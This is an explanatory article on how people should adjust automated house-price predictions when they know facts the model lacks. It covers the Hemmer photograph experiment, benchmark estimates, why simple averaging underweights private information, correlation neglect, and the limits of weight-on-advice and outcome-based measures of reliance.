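# How people adjust AI price predictions when they know something the model does not

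## A price estimate, a person and a fact the model cannot see

Computer models predict house prices from recorded facts such as size and address. The person who sets the final figure often knows something the model did not use, and has to decide how far to adjust the prediction. Researchers have studied how large these adjustments are and whether they improve the figure.

*On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which one example was a house on Schick Lane in Lakewood, California, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,922 square feet of floor space. The model predicted a price of $693,037. The screen also showed the 5% and 95% quantiles of the prediction, $375,807 and $966,721. The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and the quantiles indicate how widely those outputs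 spread. A twentieth of the distribution lies below the lower figure and a twentieth above the upper one. The gap between them is $590,914, or 85% of the prediction, so this was a rough estimate.

One group of participants also saw a photograph of the house. The model could not use the photograph because Hemmer and colleagues had trained it only on the street, the city, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the floor area. A participant might notice a new roof or a neglected garden, and would then have to estimate how many dollars it added to or took off the price.

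### Automated valuation models and what they leave out

The Lakewood prediction came from a small version of an automated valuation model, a program that lenders, tax assessors and property websites use to price a building without sending anyone to look at it. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a membership body for government officials who value property for taxation, describes such a model in its *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018) as a program that estimates market value from information "previously and separately collected". The estimate therefore cannot include information that nobody collected beforehand.

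US law has a narrower definition, covering only the models that mortgage lenders and the firms that package mortgages for investors use to value a borrower's home. Six federal agencies set quality controls for these models in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), which took effect on October 1, 2025. The agencies observe that the mortgage industry increasingly uses the models, partly because property datasets have grown, and that the models can make valuations faster and cheaper. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have their own models.

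The price model most Americans have seen is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for 116 million homes. In July 2025 its median error was 1.83% for homes on the market (half of the estimates fell within that distance of the selling price) and 7.01% for homes that were not. Zillow attributes the difference to listing data. The gap shows how much a model can improve when it gets facts it lacked, but it doesn't measure what a good kitchen is worth, because a listing normally includes the seller's asking price.

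A model may lack a fact because nobody recorded it. Zillow warns owners that its estimates do not reflect remodels they never reported, and that public records can lag behind what owners and agents know. Other facts would cost too much to record. CoreLogic, a property data company, cautions that its estimates involve no physical inspection and do not identify state of repair, renovations, aesthetics, views or aspect (the direction a house faces). A surveyor could note these on a visit, but visiting every house would use up the savings that make the models attractive.

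Other facts are hard to put into a table. IAAO counts condition among the important characteristics of a property, but cautions that this kind of data rests on subjective judgement and is harder to build into a model. Zillow's *the zestimate explained* describes a related problem with luxury homes, which have many custom features that the model does not account for.

The facts missing from a model's input also differ between models and change as models improve. Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*, used a large language model to extract features from the text of listings, where a seller might mention a park view or a short walk to the town centre. They used a second model, which handles both images and text, to sort the listing photographs into groups such as indoor views, outdoor views and floor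 plans. Both additions made the price predictions more accurate. A model like this one could take as input the photograph that only a person could use in the 2022 experiment.

### Private and public information

Private information is anything the person has that helps predict the price and that the model does not use. Public information is what the model uses and the person can also see. For the Lakewood house, the address, the rooms and the floor area are public, and the photograph is private.

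Private information must help to predict the price beyond what the model's other facts already indicate. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, withheld three facts from their model and showed them to participants. Each fact was a good predictor of price on its own. Including the rating of the house's materials and finish improved the model's accuracy by 6.23%, but including the type of heating improved it by only 0.80%, apparently because the remaining facts, such as the year of construction, already carried most of what heating indicates about price. A participant who made a big correction for the heating would mostly have been correcting for something the prediction already included.

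Papers use different names for what a person knows and the model does not. Hemmer and colleagues call it "unique human contextual information". Holstein and colleagues use "unobservables", a machine-learning term for all factors that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model, including those the person cannot see either. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a paper on how people weight an algorithm's recommendations, uses "private information". Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) also use that term in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, for what a decision-maker observes apart from the recommendation.

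A person can disagree with a model without having any private information. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the photograph experiment, separates two sources of disagreement. Information asymmetry means that the person and the model have different facts. For example, a radiologist may have talked to the patient and read the medical records, while the model has only the X-ray. Capability asymmetry means that they have the same facts but process them differently.

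Both are present in the Lakewood case. The person and the model both have the floor area, 1,922 square feet, but the model derived its relation between size and price from about 12,000 other houses, while the person may have only a vague idea of what floor space costs in southern California. Someone who raises the estimate because the photograph shows an expensive-looking street is using private information, but someone who raises it because they think three bedrooms near Los Angeles must cost more is not. Researchers cannot tell from one final estimate which reason a person had, so the experiment included a second group who saw the same facts and predictions without the photographs. Because participants were assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the photographs.

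The model can also have information that the person lacks. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* gives the example of a driving-assistance system that has laser-sensor readings the driver cannot see. In a house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), some trials hid three of the ten features from participants.

### Initial estimate, prediction, final estimate

Most of these experiments follow much the same procedure. In the photograph experiment, participants first worked through a tutorial, which included summary statistics on prices and stressed that the model had not had the images. After two practice houses they went through 15 houses in random order. For each one:

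1. The participant looked at the facts (and the photograph, in one group) and typed a price. This is the initial estimate.
2. The model's prediction appeared, with its two quantiles.
3. The participant adjusted the prediction "in the best possible way". The result is the final estimate, and the difference between it and the model's prediction is the adjustment.

Hemmer and colleagues asked for the initial estimate so that people would think about the house before seeing the AI's prediction. It also lets researchers measure how much the prediction changed someone's estimate. Participants received £5, and the most accurate tenth received another £1.

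Other researchers use different steps. In a study by Holstein and colleagues, participants saw the prediction and the facts together and gave a single estimate, so we cannot tell what they would have estimated without the prediction. They were told the actual sale price immediately after each of the first 12 of 24 houses, but got no feedback on the last 12. Such feedback lets people learn by trial and error which facts the prediction is missing. A valuer whose houses sell months later, or never, gets much less of it.

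The two-estimate version has produced large datasets. One, from an experiment by Guo and colleagues, contains 5,244 pairs of initial and assisted estimates from 437 participants, who judged a total of 240 houses. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (November 2026) used it to test policies for deciding when to ask a person for a revision.

### Mean absolute error

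Researchers mostly use the mean absolute error to compare people with models. This is the average size of the gap between estimated and actual prices, whether the estimates are too high or too low. Here is an example with three invented houses.

| House | Actual price | Model's prediction | Final estimate | Size of model's error | Size of final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $400,000 | $450,000 | $420,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
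| B | $600,000 | $570,000 | $590,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $800,000 | $760,000 | $740,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Mean | | | | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The model's mean absolute error is $40,000 and the person's adjustments bring it down to $30,000. Direction has to be left out because errors in opposite directions cancel. With their signs kept, the model's errors are +$50,000, −$30,000 and −$40,000, which average to about −$6,700 and make the model look far better than it is. (The signed average is still useful as a measure of bias, the tendency to guess too high or too low overall.)

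The person moved the estimate for House C the wrong way, but the average does not show this because the other two adjustments reduced the error by more than this one increased it. The measure is also in dollars rather than percentages, so a 10% miss on a $2,000,000 house weighs as much as ten 10% misses on $200,000 houses.

In the photograph experiment, the model's mean absolute error was $163,080, and participants with photographs did better. The average price in the dataset was $703,120, so the model's average error was nearly a quarter of the average price. Zillow's percentage errors are smaller, but they are not quite comparable because they are medians, and a few very large misses raise a mean much more than a median. A model with five facts about each house should also do worse than one that can draw on hundreds.

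### Why researchers use house prices

House prices suit these studies mainly because a sold house has a price on record, so the researcher can calculate how far off each estimate was. Participants also don't need special training. Hemmer and colleagues argue that everyone has some ability to judge a house from its size and appearance, because housing is a basic need. Holstein and colleagues add that many people find the task interesting and are already used to seeing a computer's price next to a house because of the Zestimate. Houses also have many attributes, which is why *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats home valuation as a "canonical decision". Because there are so many attributes, a researcher can withhold a few from the model and it will still work.

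Many of the experiments use home sales from Ames, a city in Iowa. In *Ames, Iowa*, De Cock (2011) published records of 2,930 homes sold there between 2006 and 2010 for students to practise regression on. The records came from the city assessor's office, and De Cock removed the variables that required special knowledge. Most of the 80 that remained are things an ordinary buyer would ask about, such as when the house was built, how big the lot is and whether the basement is finished.

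This convenient setup is less realistic than an actual valuation. Holstein and colleagues showed no photographs, and they concealed the town and sale dates so that nobody could use outside knowledge of the market. The private information they provided was a set of table entries, such as a score of 8 out of 10 for materials and finish. An assessor had already looked at the house and turned the impression into a number, which is the hard part of judging a real house in person. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts pointed to a higher price in half of them and a lower price in the other half. This was sensible, since always adjusting upward might otherwise have worked, but no real market guarantees such a balance.

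The "actual" prices in the photograph experiment are listing prices, as the 2025 article states, so a participant who predicted exactly what a buyer would pay still counted as wrong if the seller was asking for more.

The arrangement is realistic enough. IAAO describes "appraiser-assisted" models, where an appraiser reviews the results and may change them using professional judgement. The European AVM Alliance's *EAA Glossary v23* has a similar entry for a surveyor who turns a model's output into a formal valuation, though without visiting the property.

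### When an adjustment is a good one

Suppose a participant settles on $750,000 for the Lakewood house, an adjustment of $56,963. If the photograph shows a house in much better repair than the recorded facts suggest, the best possible prediction from the photograph and those facts together might be $850,000. The participant's estimate would then show over-reliance, which means giving the model's prediction more weight than the available information warrants. If the photograph shows nothing unusual and the best prediction is still about $693,000, the same estimate shows under-reliance, because the participant has given the model too little weight. If the best prediction is near $750,000, the adjustment was good judgement.

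Deciding whether the participant trusted the model too much or too little requires some estimate of how much the photograph should have changed the price. The eventual sale price is not enough, because a house can sell for more than anyone could have predicted when two buyers happen to want it in the same week, and a foolish adjustment can match the sale price by luck.

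## How large the adjustment should be

Suppose a model predicts that a house will sell for $400,000. From the same recorded facts, a person would value the house at $330,000. The person also sees a renovated kitchen, which the model has no data on, and judges that it adds $30,000. Their initial estimate is therefore $360,000. Assume for now that the model is right about the recorded facts and the person is right about the kitchen. The best estimate is then $430,000, which is higher than both the model's prediction and the person's initial estimate.

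A person looking only at the two figures, $360,000 and $400,000, would have no reason to go above them. To see why $430,000 is right, they have to split their own estimate into the part based on the recorded facts and the part based on the kitchen.

### The benchmark estimate

The price of a house depends on public facts, private facts and noise. Noise is whatever nobody could have known beforehand, such as a buyer who falls in love with the garden. Since nobody can predict the noise, the best anyone can do is to predict the average price of houses with the same public and private facts. This is the benchmark estimate, and it has two parts:

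benchmark estimate = expected price from the public facts alone + value of the private information

The value of the private information in a particular case is how much the expected price changes when someone adds the private facts to the public ones. It can be negative, for example if the person sees damp. If the model uses the public facts well, its prediction equals the expected price given those facts, so the right adjustment equals the value of the private information, here $30,000. The right adjustment doesn't depend on what the person thinks the public facts are worth.

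(Strictly speaking, the average price is the best prediction for someone who wants to minimise squared errors. For the mean absolute error the best prediction is the median price, which is a little lower when a few houses sell for far more than the rest. The examples below ignore the difference.)

The person also has to measure the adjustment from the average price of houses with the same recorded facts. Suppose the model predicts $400,000 for all of these houses, but half have renovated kitchens and sell for $60,000 more than the others. A model that has learned well from past sales will predict the average, which is $30,000 too low for the renovated houses and $30,000 too high for the rest. Someone who sees a new kitchen should therefore add $30,000, not the full $60,000, and someone who sees an old kitchen should subtract $30,000. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in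 Algorithmic Prediction*, describe human expertise in much this way, as the ability to distinguish cases that "look the same" to an algorithm.

### What a simple average does

A natural compromise is to split the difference between $360,000 and $400,000. This gives a worse answer than leaving the model alone.

| Estimate | Figure | Distance below the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's initial estimate | $360,000 | $70,000 |
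| Simple average | $380,000 | $50,000 |
| Model's prediction | $400,000 | $30,000 |
| Benchmark estimate | $430,000 | $0 |

Averaging moves the model's figure in the wrong direction. The person knows something good about the house but ends up $20,000 below the model's prediction, because misreading the public facts (−$70,000) outweighs the kitchen (+$30,000). Other weights don't solve the problem, since every weighted average lies between the two figures and $430,000 is above both. To get from $360,000 to $430,000, the person would have to move 1.75 times the distance to the model's prediction.

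If w is the weight on the model's prediction, then:

distance from benchmark = (1 − w) × misreading of public facts − w × value of private information

With w at one half, this is half of −$70,000 minus half of $30,000, or −$50,000. Raising the weight on the model removes more of the misreading but also more of the kitchen's value. A person who adds the $30,000 to the model's prediction avoids this trade-off, because their misreading does not enter the final estimate. They can find the $30,000 by taking their own estimate of $360,000 and subtracting the $330,000 they would have guessed without seeing the kitchen. The misreading cancels because it is in both figures.

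*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* uses a formal model to compare giving an algorithm a person's complete forecast with giving it only their adjustment for private information. Predictions are more accurate with only the adjustment, and the advantage grows with the random error people make in using public information. If forecasters are perfectly consistent, both methods are equally accurate.

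### The shared-information problem

The person and the model both based their estimates of the $400,000 house partly on its address and floor area. Agreement between them would therefore have been weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had used different information. If the recorded floor area is wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove the error.

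*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives an example in which two forecasters each see a coin flip and then put the probability of an event at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips of the same coin, it is 4/5. Each flip doubles the odds, so two flips take them from 1:1 to 4:1. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody could work out the right combination from them alone.

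With prices, the simplest way to handle the overlap is to treat the price as a sum of independent pieces of information. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) describes such a model, where each piece is known to some of the experts and the best estimate is the sum of all the pieces, each counted once. For the $400,000 house, the pieces are the value the public facts indicate and the value the kitchen adds.

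Averaging breaks this rule even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the person had read the public facts correctly and started at $430,000. The average with the model's prediction would be $415,000. Only the person's estimate includes the kitchen, so averaging halves the kitchen's weight. The public facts keep their full weight because both estimates include them.

Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, argues that an average gives information known to everyone exactly the right weight but gives private information too little. Some researchers instead describe the fault as counting shared information too many times, which Satopää considers not quite accurate. Satopää also proves a more general result for forecasters who use their own information accurately, when that information is finite. Any method that gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest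 forecasts whenever they differ wastes or distorts some of that information. In one of Satopää's examples, one doctor has seen only a patient's scan and another has seen only the blood test, and each gives the patient a 0.9 probability of being healthy. Every kind of average gives 0.9, but someone who saw both clean results would be more confident.

The theorem applies to a decision-maker who sees only the forecasts. Someone adjusting a house price also knows how much of their own estimate comes from what they know about the kitchen. Someone combining a crowd's estimates has to infer how much of them comes from private information, and one way is to ask each person for a second number. Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* develops a method in which each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. People with only shared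 information should give the same number twice, so a gap between the two suggests private information. The method then moves the crowd's average estimate further away from its average guess.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows, and proposes a correction twice as large as the smallest one Palley and Soll considered. Rilling tested it on data from twelve experiments, and it beat the simple average in all of them. In one, 49 people guessed the prices of pictured groceries, and the correction reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 8.90 to 7.79. The experiments involved no algorithm, but the correction follows the same logic as adding the kitchen's value to $400,000, since both identify the private information and give it more weight than an average would.

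### When averaging works well

Averaging has a good record, though. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* examined five business forecasting situations and found that combining a statistical model's forecast with a manager's always did better than using either alone. The combination raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two. The paper's subtitle gives the recommended weights, "50% Model + 50% Manager".

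The previous formula shows when a fifty-fifty rule will work. Suppose that, over many houses, people's misreadings of the public facts and the values of their private information both average zero and are unrelated to each other. An equal average then beats the model alone if the root-mean-square misreading is less than about 1.7 (√3) times the root-mean-square private value. It beats the person alone if the private value is less than about 1.7 times the misreading, measured the same way. So the rule suits cases where the private information and the person's misreadings are of roughly similar size.

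The kitchen example falls outside this range, since $70,000 is 2.3 times $30,000. If those amounts were typical across many houses, an equal average would miss the benchmark by about $38,100, while the model alone would miss it by $30,000. The best fixed weight on the model would be about 84%, which would only reduce the typical miss to $27,600. Someone who read the private facts correctly and added their value to the prediction would match the benchmark every time, but *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people tend towards a fixed weight.

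*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the term bracketing for cases where two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Whenever this happens, the average of the estimates misses by less than the mean of their two separate errors. In the kitchen example both estimates are below $430,000, so if the house sells for that price, the average misses by $50,000, the same as the mean of the two errors. But when one judge is much better than the other, the average can beat that mean and still be less accurate than the better judge. If the person had said $560,000, the two estimates would have bracketed the price, but the average of $480,000 would still have been further from it than the model's prediction.

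*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* compares statistical forecasts of monthly drug sales with those of about fifty experts. It finds that the best weights move towards fifty-fifty as actual sales fall between the two forecasts more often (bracketing). Experts who had more experience and departed modestly from the model deserved the most weight. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averaging can help even though expert forecasts tend to be biased. It separates an expert's forecast into a part that an equation can reproduce and a part that comes from unobserved intuition. The intuition may contain private information, but it may also contain error, and the two cannot be told apart in a sales record until the outcome is known.

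Averaging also works when many people look at the same thing and make different mistakes. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Satopää points out that everyone was assessing roughly the same information, so averaging lost little private knowledge. With one person and one model, there are only two errors to average, and the person may be the only one with evidence about the kitchen.

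### A Bayesian model of overlap

In February 2026, Amin and colleagues published a model of what happens when a person fails to account for the overlap between their own information and an AI's. The model applies to any numerical estimate, such as a house price.

Before looking at any evidence, the person has a rough idea of the price, called the prior. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is τ₀, and higher precision means less uncertainty. The evidence consists of many small cues, each a noisy reading of the price. The person averages the cues they have into a signal with precision τₕ, and the AI averages its own cues into a signal with precision τₐ. The parameter λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

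An ideal user would pick out the new part of the AI's signal and could never do worse on average for having seen it. Amin and colleagues compare this user with one who shows correlation neglect, which means treating the two signals as independent when they overlap. Such a person weights the prior and both signals by their precisions, as would be correct for independent evidence, and so counts the shared cues twice. Their expected squared error, or loss, is:

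loss = 1/T + 2λτₐ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

The first term is what the loss would be if the signals really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's loss is 1/(τ₀ + τₕ). Comparing the two and simplifying shows that the AI helps only if:

τₐ > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τₕ)

When λ is below 1/2, the right-hand side is negative, so any AI with some information satisfies the condition. Less than half of what the AI contributes is repetition, so the new evidence outweighs the double-counting. When λ is above 1/2, the AI has to be precise enough to make up for the repetition, and one that isn't makes the person's estimates worse.

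Suppose the prior and the person's signal each have a standard deviation of $100,000, and the AI's signal has half the precision of either. A person working alone would then have a typical error of $70,700.

| λ | Typical error, ideal use of the AI | Typical error, correlation neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $63,200 | $63,200 |
| 0.5 | $68,300 | $69,300 |
| 0.8 | $70,200 | $72,700 |

At λ = 0.8, little is left to gain, and a person who neglects the overlap does worse than if they had never seen the prediction. A more precise AI could still help them, but in this example, once λ passes 0.75, no level of AI precision makes the person and AI together do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

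Some evidence suggests that professionals make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which complicates matters because discounting the AI also discounts the evidence they were counting twice.

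For yes-or-no decisions, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) add this discount to the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They multiply the weight given to the AI's evidence by a trust factor, where 1 means no discount. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can do harm only if λ exceeds 1 minus half the trust factor. The threshold is again 1/2 with full trust, and it rises to 3/4 when the trust factor is 0.5. Distrust can therefore protect people from double-counting, but it also makes them lose useful information when the AI is strong.

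They then estimated these quantities from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 language models. Trust was 0.285, and λ was only 0.07 for one model and 0.13 for the other, so double-counting was unlikely to do harm. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but were not enough to determine how aware of it people were. The experiment did not involve price estimation, and λ varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning.

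The value of λ for a house is hard to determine. The person can see every fact the model uses, which suggests a λ of 1, but the model has learned from thousands of sales what those facts are worth, and a newcomer to the area has not. A local estate agent who remembers many of the same sales would have a higher λ than the newcomer. Giving the model photographs could also raise λ, since it would then rely on things the person also sees.

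The Amin model also assumes that people read their own cues correctly and go wrong only in combining them with the AI's, through correlation neglect. The person who valued the public facts at $330,000 misread those facts. Either mistake can make the final estimate wrong, and correcting one does not correct the other.

### If the model is wrong about the public facts

So far the model has used the public facts well. If it doesn't, the right adjustment has an extra part:

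right adjustment = value of the private information + correction for the model's error on the public facts

Suppose houses with these recorded facts sell for $420,000 on average, so the model's prediction is $20,000 too low. The benchmark is then $450,000 and the right adjustment is $50,000. The person needs evidence for the extra $20,000, such as a run of similar houses that sold above the model's predictions. A feeling that the prediction is low is not enough, because it may come from the same misreading that produced the $330,000.

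Even a run of past sales can mislead. If the houses that sold above their predictions mostly had renovated kitchens, part of the $20,000 comes from the kitchens, and someone who adds the full $20,000 to the $30,000 counts that part twice.

An out-of-date model is easier to correct if the person knows how prices have changed since its last data. If they have risen 5%, a $400,000 prediction should go up by $20,000 before any adjustment for the kitchen. The price rise is also private information, but the person should check that the model's operator has not already adjusted the prediction for it.

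A wide range around $400,000 doesn't by itself justify an adjustment, because a model can be uncertain without being biased, and an unbiased model is as likely to overestimate the price as to underestimate it. The source of the uncertainty matters. If the range is wide because similar-looking houses differ in condition, the model may be using the public facts well, and a look at the kitchen will be especially useful. The person should still add $30,000 to the model's $400,000 prediction.

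If the range is wide because the model was trained on few houses like this one, its estimate from the public facts may be off, and the person's own estimate from those facts deserves some weight. Suppose the model's estimates in such cases are typically wrong by $35,000 and the person's by $70,000, with unrelated errors and no bias in either. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives 80% to the model and 20% to the person. The weighted average is $386,000. The person should average only the part of the price that both have estimated, then add the full $30,000 for the kitchen, which gives $416,000.

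### If the person is unsure what the private fact is worth

The $30,000 for the kitchen may also be wrong. If it is the person's careful average of what the kitchen might be worth, say from $10,000 to $50,000, it is still the right adjustment. The uncertainty makes the final estimate less reliable but doesn't make it higher or lower.

An adjustment based on a first impression should be smaller than the impression itself. People overvalue some kitchens and undervalue others at first sight, and the most striking impressions are the most likely to be exaggerated. How much smaller the adjustment should be depends on how reliable such impressions are. Suppose that for houses like this the private information is typically worth $30,000 in either direction, and the person's impression is also $30,000. If the person's impressions are typically wrong by $15,000, the best adjustment is 80% of the impression,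 or $24,000. If they are typically wrong by $30,000, the best adjustment is half the impression, or $15,000, and the final estimate should be $415,000.

Palley and Soll's model uses the same kind of weighting. Each signal, shared or private, is an average of some number of observations and is weighted in proportion to that number. If the private signal is based on one observation and the shared signal on nine, the private signal gets a tenth of the weight. An impression from a quick look at a photograph of a kitchen may deserve little more weight than that, but a builder who has inspected the wiring and knows what the work cost has reason to adjust by nearly the full amount.

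## What an adjustment shows about reliance

Suppose the person who valued the house at $360,000 sees the model's prediction of $400,000 and settles on $390,000. They have moved three quarters of the way to the model's prediction. As with the Lakewood house, these figures alone don't show whether the person relied on the model too much or too little.

### Weight on advice

Most experiments on advice measure reliance by how far people move:

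weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (model's prediction − initial estimate)

In the example, the weight is $30,000 divided by $40,000, or 0.75. It is 0 for a person who ignores the prediction and 1 for a person who adopts it. Researchers use the same measure for human advice. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, notes that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although someone advised by one randomly chosen person should generally move halfway.

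Small adjustments can produce extreme weights when the initial estimate is close to the prediction. If the prediction is $400,000, someone who moves from $399,000 to $403,000 has a weight of 4, despite changing their estimate by only 1%. If the initial estimate equals the prediction, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore cap or exclude some values. Logg and colleagues count any value above 1 as 1 and any value below 0 as 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same in one of its summaries, after dropping every round in which the advice was less than five units from the initial estimate. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which reports a stock-price experiment, excludes the roughly 10% of observations outside the range from 0 to 1, though the pattern was similar with them included.

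This is reasonable if the unusual values are mostly mistakes, but when people have private information, some of those values are the best answers in the dataset. Three people have all seen the kitchen worth $30,000, and all give a final estimate of $430,000, which is exactly the benchmark.

| Initial estimate | Weight on advice | After cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $360,000 | 1.75 | 1, the same as copying the model |
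| $400,000 | None (zero denominator) | Dropped |
| $410,000 | −2 | 0, the same as ignoring the model |

The person who started at $410,000 made good use of the model. They had valued the public facts at $380,000, saw from the prediction that this was $20,000 too low, and corrected it. But their cleaned weight is the same as if they had never looked at the prediction.

### One weight, three meanings

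Weights inside the range are ambiguous too. The person who went from $360,000 to $390,000 has a weight of 0.75 in each of these cases:

| What the person knows | Benchmark estimate | Weight that would reach it | Final estimate minus benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the model lacks | $400,000 | 1 | −$10,000 |
| A damp basement, worth −$30,000 | $370,000 | 0.25 | +$20,000 |
| A renovated kitchen, worth +$30,000 | $430,000 | 1.75 | −$40,000 |

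If the person has no private information, they under-rely on the model, because they should have gone all the way to $400,000. If they know about the damp basement, they over-rely on it, because they should have stopped at $370,000.

When the kitchen is included, a single weight between 0 and 1 can't describe how much the person relied on the model, because they trusted it too little about the public facts and too much about the kitchen. The $40,000 shortfall consists of a quarter of their misreading of the public facts ($17,500) and three quarters of the kitchen's value ($22,500).

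### Regression and distance from the benchmark

With enough houses, a researcher can estimate separately how people respond to the model and to the private facts, by fitting an equation to their final estimates:

final estimate = constant + b × model's prediction + c × private fact + error

In the earlier example, the predictions are $30,000 too low for houses with renovated kitchens and $30,000 too high for the others. If the researcher codes a renovated kitchen as +1 and an old one as −1, a person who always gives the benchmark estimate has b = 1 and c = $30,000. Someone with b = 1 and c = $10,000 gives the model's prediction the right weight but adjusts too little for the kitchen. Someone with b = 0.6 and c = $30,000 adjusts correctly for the kitchen but relies too little on the model. The researcher can find the right values of b and c by fitting the same equation to the actual prices.

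The private fact has to be expressed as a number, which is easy for a materials score and hard for a photograph. Another problem is that b would be well above zero even for someone who never saw the predictions, because people and models both give higher prices to bigger houses.

One remedy is to include the initial estimate in a regression equation. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes replacing the ratio with such regressions. It argues that the ratio has several measurement problems and ties researchers to one type of experiment. Kämmer (2023) reports that Dalal and Baines also think advice research relies too strongly on weight on advice and should move to polynomial regression, which can capture nonlinear relationships.

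Switching methods can change the measured reliance even for the same people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that a simple regression weight is an average of the individual weights on advice, each counted in proportion to the squared distance between the advice and the initial estimate. A house where the person starts $80,000 from the model counts four times as much as one where they start $40,000 away. This stops tiny denominators from dominating the result, but it gives most of the influence to cases where the person starts far from the model, and people may behave differently in those cases. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier studies in which people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. If that holds for house prices, the regression weight will be lower than the plain average.

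A stronger remedy is to randomise the advice, so that any difference between groups must come from it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, did this with 400 employed adults in South Korea, who divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their own. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. This average includes the 19% of participants who changed nothing; those who did revise made about half of the suggested change. No portfolio was uniquely correct, so we can't say whether 37% was too much or too little.

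Distance from the benchmark, in the last column of the table above, is the most direct measure of whether the person's final prediction was accurate. But it doesn't explain why they missed, and researchers have to estimate the benchmark from sales of houses with the same public and private facts. Such sales may be scarce. An experiment on private information needs both this distance and the regression.

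### Judging reliance by the outcome

For yes-or-no questions, researchers often judge reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer before and after they see the advice, and count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. They then calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong and the AI right, how often the person switched to the correct answer.
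- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right and the AI wrong, how often the person kept the correct answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. In the group that got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They read the 72% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. It also means that people switched in 28% of cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 30% when it was right. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad, and who usually stuck to their first answer, would have produced similar figures.

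Researchers also use different labels for the same behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, compares three schemes for classifying reliance. If a person starts with the wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, the case counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

These schemes fit prices badly. Almost no price estimate is exactly right, so a researcher would have to replace "correct" with something like "closer than the other estimate". The schemes also have no obvious place for a figure that neither side proposed. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "reliance" only for cases where the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, and treats combinations of the two separately. On that definition,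 the person who correctly sets the price at $430,000 is not relying on either the AI's estimate or their own.

A more serious objection to scoring adjustments by outcome, for yes-or-no questions and prices alike, is that outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose two houses have the same recorded facts and the same renovated kitchen. The model predicts $400,000 for both, and a careful person adjusts both predictions to $430,000. One house sells for $460,000 and the other for $395,000. The adjustment cuts the model's error from $60,000 to $30,000 on the first house but raises it from $5,000 to $35,000 on the second. Scoring by outcome would count the same judgement, based on the same evidence, as right for one house and wrong for the other.

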